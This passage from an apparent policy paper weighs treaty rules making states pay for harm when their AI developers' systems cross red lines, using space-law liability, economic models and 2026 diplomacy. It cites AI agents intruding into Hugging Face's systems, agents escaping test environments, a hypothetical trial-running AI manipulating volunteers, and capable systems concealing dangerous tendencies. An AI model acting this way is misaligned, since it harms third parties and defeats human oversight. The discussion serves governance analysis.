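If the treaty followed Cheng's reading of Article VI and treated a private developer's crossing as the home state's own breach, the state would lose the defence every time. A treaty that required only due diligence would remove the defence only if the state had supervised the developer carelessly.

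If the defence were removed after every crossing, a rival government could secretly manipulate a model into attacking computers in the rival's own country, then demand full compensation for damage it had arranged. A better clause would remove the defence only if the home state had authorized the forbidden activity, or had failed to license and inspect the developer as the treaty required. This would give a careful government a financial advantage over a careless one after the same accident, which absolute liability does not otherwise do.

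Under this rule, compensation would depend partly on whether the state had respected the prohibition. But the rule would change only the amount paid for damage, so it would not have given Australia a claim.

### Payment for a crossing without damage

The smallest change that would have helped Australia is to count the reasonable cost of responding to a crossing as damage. For a foreign company in Hugging Face's position, this would include investigating the intrusion, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. It would probably not include the stricter controls and better alarms that Hugging Face also installed, because these left its systems safer than before. The rule would still be liability for damage, since the state would pay only what the victim had lost. But the sums might be too small to change anyone's behaviour, because a few weeks of forensic work costs very little compared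 with training a leading model.

Weil would make the payment reflect how much worse a crossing could have been. In his example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Those people can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the company was using a system that would deceive people, and a more cunning one might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Weil would add punitive damages for creating that larger risk.

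The size of the punitive damages depends on how often near misses happen. If a catastrophe would cause $5 trillion of harm and 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, courts could charge $5 billion for each near miss, and developers would pay for the whole risk before a catastrophe happened. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, courts would have to charge $500 billion for each, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then fail to deter the most extreme risks. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as regulators do for medicines.

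This partly answers the objection that nobody can collect money after an irreversible loss of control, because the developer pays earlier, for smaller accidents of the same kind. The answer fails if the most dangerous systems are also the best at hiding what they would do, since they might cause no near misses. Courts would also have to estimate a risk that nobody can yet measure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could argue that its agents had only simulated destructive commands, and Hugging Face could reply that nothing had prevented the agents from running them for real.

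Weil's proposal requires some actual harm that a court can compensate, so a developer would owe nothing for a copy of an AI system that engineers deleted before it did anything. Once there is harm, the award depends on the risk and may be thousands of times larger than the loss. Weil designed the proposal for lawsuits against companies. To apply it to states, a treaty would have to depart from Article XII of the Liability Convention, which Perry reads as ruling out punitive damages.

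The general law of state responsibility already provides remedies for breaches that do no material damage. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which Chesterman describes as accepted custom, a state that breaches an obligation must stop and, if circumstances require, promise not to do it again. If neither restoring the situation nor paying money can make up for the injury, the state owes "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. In *Corfu Channel*, for example, the Court held Albania responsible for the mines, but also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for more mines without permission. Albania received no money for this violation because the Court considered its own declaration sufficient satisfaction.

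Under such a rule, Australia could have demanded an acknowledgement from the US government and a promise to supervise OpenAI's tests, instead of only an apology from the company. But this is responsibility for a breach, which differs from liability for damage because the state must have broken its own obligation. Either the treaty would have to say that a crossing by a company's system puts the home state in breach, or Australia would have to show that the United States had supervised OpenAI carelessly. An apology may also do little to deter a wealthy government.

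A treaty could instead set a fixed sum for every crossing, whether or not it did harm. At $10 million each, 80 crossings would cost a home state $800 million. The treaty would have to define what counts as one crossing. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the United States might owe $10 million if the whole intrusion counted as one crossing, or about $7 billion if each agent's part counted separately. If no state had suffered harm, the money could go into a fund that helps poorer countries investigate AI incidents.

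Such a fixed sum is a penalty, even if the treaty calls it compensation. It would enforce red lines on surveillance and impersonation as well as those on physical dangers, regardless of the victim's nationality or losses. But if the sum were too low, governments could again treat it as the price of a crossing. It might also encourage secrecy. Victims usually notice damage and complain, but a crossing that harms nobody may be known only to the developer, which would have a financial reason to keep quiet if its government could recover the penalty from it.

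The treaty would therefore need inspectors and a duty to report. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but HSF Kramer explains that whether an incident counts as serious depends on its consequences. A reporting rule for red lines would have to cover crossings that had no consequences.

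## Whether states would accept the debt and act on it

A duty to pay compensation can improve the supervision of AI developers only if the governments that host the leading developers accept that duty and governments that owe money respond by supervising. Economists have studied for decades how liability changes behaviour, mostly in companies and drivers, and much of their theory applies to states.

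### Care and scale

Liability can affect both how carefully someone carries out a risky activity and how much of it they do. A trucking firm that is liable only for negligence owes nothing for accidents that happen despite good training and maintenance, so it can ignore them when it decides how many trucks to run. Under strict liability the firm also pays for those accidents, so it will drop any route whose accidents cost more than the route earns.

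Strict liability has less effect when the debtor cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models a party whose precautions cost it x and lower the probability, p(x), of an accident that does harm L. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L. A party that must pay L after every accident has a reason to minimize this sum. But a party whose assets, y, are less than L can lose only y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead and takes too few precautions. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and someone with very little takes no precautions. Parties that cannot pay in full also take on too many risky activities. In one of Shavell's examples, a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

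A rich state can refuse to pay even though it has the money. Under the Liability Convention, a Claims Commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it. If a government does not expect to pay a debt, the debt affects its decisions no more than one it cannot pay.

### An illustration of the expected debt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year that a home state's developers cause a crossing that does $10 billion of damage abroad. Under absolute liability, the state's expected debt is $200 million a year. If the state would pay only a fifth of any award, its expected payment falls to $40 million. If it would pay about half, as the Soviet Union did for Cosmos 954, its expected payment is $100 million.

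Suppose also that an inspection programme costing $30 million a year would cut the chance of a crossing to 1%. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm each year, so it is well worth running. The table shows the state's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, assuming that a state meets its duty of care by running the programme.

| Rule and payment | Without inspections | With inspections | Cheaper choice |
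|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability, state pays in full | 200 | 130 | Inspect |
| Absolute liability, state pays a fifth | 40 | 50 | Do not inspect |
| Duty of care, state pays in full | 200 | 30 | Inspect |
| Duty of care, state pays a fifth | 40 | 30 | Inspect |

If a state pays only a fifth of what it owes, inspecting cuts its expected payments under absolute liability by $20 million, which is less than the inspection programme costs. Under a duty of care, inspecting eliminates the full $40 million in expected payments. Shavell finds more generally that inability to pay weakens strict liability more than negligence, because a careful party escapes negligence liability entirely.

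The duty of care loses this advantage if victims cannot prove what a foreign government did. If they could prove carelessness only half the time, a careless state that paid a fifth would expect to pay $20 million, and not inspecting would again be cheaper. For a reluctant state, the better rule depends on whether it is harder to make the state pay or to prove that it was careless.

### Charging a state for a company's harm

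In the illustration, the company creates the risk and the state owes the money. Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, compare this to the rule that makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work. They explain that the rule would make no difference if employees could pay every judgment, victims could always collect from them, and employers and employees could bargain freely over who bore the cost, because the two would then reach the same deal whichever of them the law held liable. AI does not fit these assumptions, since a developer may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, and a hospital abroad may be unable to sue it or collect from it.

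Posner and Sykes conclude that a state should be responsible for harm its citizens do to other states only if remedies against the citizens are inadequate and the state can monitor them at reasonable cost. They think states have relatively little control over private citizens, which is why international law normally requires states only to give foreigners fair access to their courts. In the *Janes* case of 1925, a former employee murdered the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico and escaped on foot. The police took more than an hour to assemble a mounted posse and never caught him. The tribunal made Mexico pay for failing to pursue the murderer properly, but not for the death.

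The economic theory supports holding a leading AI developer's home state liable, because such a developer is much easier to monitor than an ordinary citizen. It gives much less support to holding a state liable for a programmer who modifies a published model at home, because no government can easily watch everyone who owns a computer.

Governments are less certain to respond to liability than companies are. Officials have budgets to protect, and paying foreigners wins them few votes, so they should want to avoid the debt. But Posner and Sykes knew of no empirical research showing that public bodies respond by preventing harm cheaply, and they called the idea an "optimistic conjecture". Voters may care far more about other issues. An authoritarian government that values international cooperation might police its officials better than a democracy would, but a leader who answers to nobody might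 ignore the debt.

Posner and Sykes expect liability to have an even less certain effect on how much governments do. A business raises its prices to cover the cost, so its customers buy less, but governments mostly do not sell their services. Having to pay for war crimes might make an army train its soldiers better, but it would seldom decide whether a country went to war. Similarly, a government that expects AI to bring wealth and military power would be unlikely to shrink the industry to save $200 million a year. Liability could still affect the scale of AI development if the government charged developers for the expected debt, because they might then drop risky projects that earned little.

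### Evidence from space licensing

Space law provides little evidence on the theory, even though Launching States have been subject to absolute liability for more than 50 years. The Congressional Research Service found that treaty responsibilities were only one of Congress's motives for requiring launch insurance in 1988. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorize and supervise private missions whether or not they might owe compensation, and even without a treaty, governments have reasons to regulate rockets that fly near their own towns. Nobody seems to have separated these motives from the fear of paying foreign victims.

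The Dutch and British rights of recourse are better evidence that states respond to liability, since a government that owed foreigners nothing would have no such payments to recover. These rights protect the two governments' budgets, but they make launches safer only if they make operators more careful.

The FAA's decisions on Starship after debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands are consistent with the theory. The agency required more care by enlarging the area that aircraft had to avoid, while allowing many more launches. But the FAA also has to protect American passengers, so liability to foreigners may have had little to do with the larger area.

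Absolute liability can be compared with the rule for damage in orbit, where states are liable only if they are at fault. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, argues that fault is essentially impossible to prove without an agreed standard of care, so the rule cannot discourage states from creating debris. Officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh costs and benefits when deciding how far to follow the UN's voluntary guidelines on sustainability. This suggests that an unenforceable rule has little effect, but it does not suggest that the agencies would behave better under absolute liability.

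### Whether liability rewards concealment

Governments can also reduce their expected debt by making crossings harder to trace. Posner and Sykes mention that an employer may avoid monitoring its staff because the records could help people who sue it. Under a duty of care, a government has a similar reason to avoid written inspection reports, since they would show what it knew. Those reports matter less under absolute liability, but the claimant still has to prove that a crossing happened, that it caused the damage and where the system came from. The home state and its developer could therefore both gain if the logs disappeared.

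Suppose a crossing does $100 million of damage abroad, and the victims have an even chance of tracing it without the home state's help. The home state would owe $100 million if it admitted the crossing, but could expect to pay $50 million on average if it stayed silent. A 20% discount for prompt disclosure would not make admission the less expensive choice, because the state would still owe $80 million.

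Posner and Sykes suggest doubling the damages when victims can trace only half of such harm. The silent state would then expect to pay $100 million, the same as the honest one. They do not regard this as punishment, because it only makes the expected payment equal the harm. A treaty could apply the multiple only to crossings that a state had hidden, and set it somewhat above two so that disclosure was cheaper than concealment. Posner and Sykes think that most violations by states are easy to detect and seldom need such an adjustment, but crossings by AI systems could be an exception. The multiple would not help against a state that refused to pay.

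### Why the space powers agreed in 1972

The superpowers risked fairly little by signing the Liability Convention. Sandler describes the space treaties as products of a time when only three states had launched satellites and governments were the sole actors in space. The number is right for 1967. Japan, China and Britain had also launched satellites on their own rockets by the time the Convention opened for signature in March 1972, but the group was still small.

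Each member of the group was also a possible victim. In 1962, a piece of the Soviet spacecraft Sputnik 4 landed on a street in Manitowoc, Wisconsin, and an American satellite could just as easily have dropped debris on a Soviet town. Damage was likely to be rare and local, so even unlimited liability would probably not cost much. Because governments ran almost all launches, they were mostly promising to pay for their own accidents.

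AI resembles early spaceflight in that two countries, the United States and China, lead the field. But the costs and benefits of a treaty would be spread much less evenly than they were for spaceflight. Both governments would be promising to pay for damage caused by private companies, and one escaped system could do damage in many countries at once. Dozens of countries without a leading developer would have much to gain and little to pay.

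The United States and China might also disagree about what to cover, because each could easily favour a rule that would mostly bind the other. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, interviewed Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University. Webster described China as leading in powerful models that anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers. A rule that made the home state liable for every copy of a published model would therefore burden China heavily. A rule about agents that escape during testing would burden the United States more, judging by the incidents disclosed in 2026.

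Treaties have also become harder to conclude. Sandler considers it unrealistic to expect the more than 110 parties to the Outer Space Treaty to agree on amendments. Governments have been slow to accept liability rules even in areas where they already cooperate. In 1999, the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted a protocol on compensation, but 25 years later too few states had ratified it to bring it into force, even though it makes private parties, not governments, the main debtors.

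### Where governments and the UN stood in late 2026

On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* He said the country would instead watch AI through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A treaty that made the United States pay for its companies' AI accidents would go much further than the oversight he rejected.

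Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the subject of state liability. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Pringle (2026) reported his view that AI companies, not the government, must bear responsibility: "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." This could be compatible with a treaty under which the United States compensated foreign victims and recovered every dollar from the developer, but it would not be if taxpayers had to cover whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay.

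Recovering the money might be difficult under current law. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts cited in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say American law may not cover agents that act on their own.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Webster told Hendrix that Xi spoke of continued openness and open-source AI, but also stressed safety and security. Webster found the signals unclear and thought Beijing might still restrict a model it considered too dangerous. In September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that neither China nor the United States supported the call.

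Other governments were more willing to consider rules. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of AI and large technology companies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted countries to be able to audit AI models, but he also said France would take part in the race to build them, as Xinhua reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A country that plans to build such models has to consider that it may owe compensation as well as receive it.

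UN officials mostly asked for red lines, oversight and shared information. On September 7, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said an AI system that escapes its testing environment is too powerful.

At the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*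 (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because society held their makers to account. He did not mention the space treaties in the reported remarks, and his comparison favours holding developers accountable for their products.

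The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The call says all providers of advanced AI should be accountable to shared thresholds, but it does not specify the enforcement mechanisms or mention state liability. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

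None of these officials or campaigners is reported to have proposed that states pay for damage done by their companies' AI systems. The *Global Call* presents red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival governments can agree. Campaigners have a practical reason to leave out a duty to pay, since it would give the United States and China another reason to refuse.

### What could change the answer

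The United States and China might accept a debt to each other more readily than a debt to everyone. Suppose each exposes the other to the illustration's 2% chance of $10 billion in damage. Each then expects to pay $200 million a year and to receive $200 million, so the agreement costs neither anything on average. Each can still save $100 million in expected payments by spending $30 million on inspections. This calculation works only if each expects the other to pay. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on US–Chinese cyber discussions for more than a decade, told Hendrix that trust between the two governments is low.

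States might not need a treaty. Webster mentioned the idea of AI Safety in Parallel, from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, under which each country takes its own measures to reduce risk without a formal deal. Countries could apply this idea to liability by each passing a law to compensate victims in any country that offered the same protection in return.

A cap on liability would make the debt easier for states to accept, but it would weaken the incentive just as partial payment does. With a cap of $2 billion, the state in the illustration would again face an expected debt of $40 million, and its inspections would cost more than they saved. They would pay for themselves only if the cap were above $3 billion. Victims might still be better off with a modest cap if states would honour it but ignore unlimited liability.

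An insurance pool could reduce the risk of non-payment, because member states would contribute before any accident. But pools can also make members less careful. If 20 states shared every loss equally, the home state would bear only $500 million of its own $10 billion accident. Its inspections would still cost $30 million but would then save it $5 million a year in expected payments. Shavell finds that insurance preserves the incentive to take care if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. The pool would therefore need its own inspectors and would have to charge careless governments more.

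A regional treaty could start without the United States or China, possibly among the European countries whose leaders asked for binding measures. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have also issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Bridgetown summit took into account, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But a treaty among such countries would not bind the home governments of most leading developers. Its members could instead require foreign companies to show that they had enough money or insurance before selling AI services there. Shavell (2005) examines such minimum asset requirements as a remedy for parties that could not otherwise pay for the harm they do. The requirement would protect some victims, but the developer would pay instead of its home state.

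A serious accident might persuade the leading governments to negotiate. Nguyen doubted that the United States and China would agree to anything about openly published models until a major incident forced them to, and he thought a global agreement on AI would be impossible without both countries. The Hugging Face intrusion helped bring AI before the Security Council, but it did not win American support for international oversight.

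After Chernobyl, governments adopted conventions on early warning and emergency assistance within five months. They did not agree on major improvements to the Vienna Convention's compensation rules until 1997, and they kept the main liability on the operators of nuclear plants. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to a duty to warn other countries long before a duty to pay them. It could also make the home state more reluctant to accept liability for future accidents, since it would have just seen how much one could cost. Governments negotiated the 1972 Space Liability Convention before any of them had received a bill for a fallen satellite.
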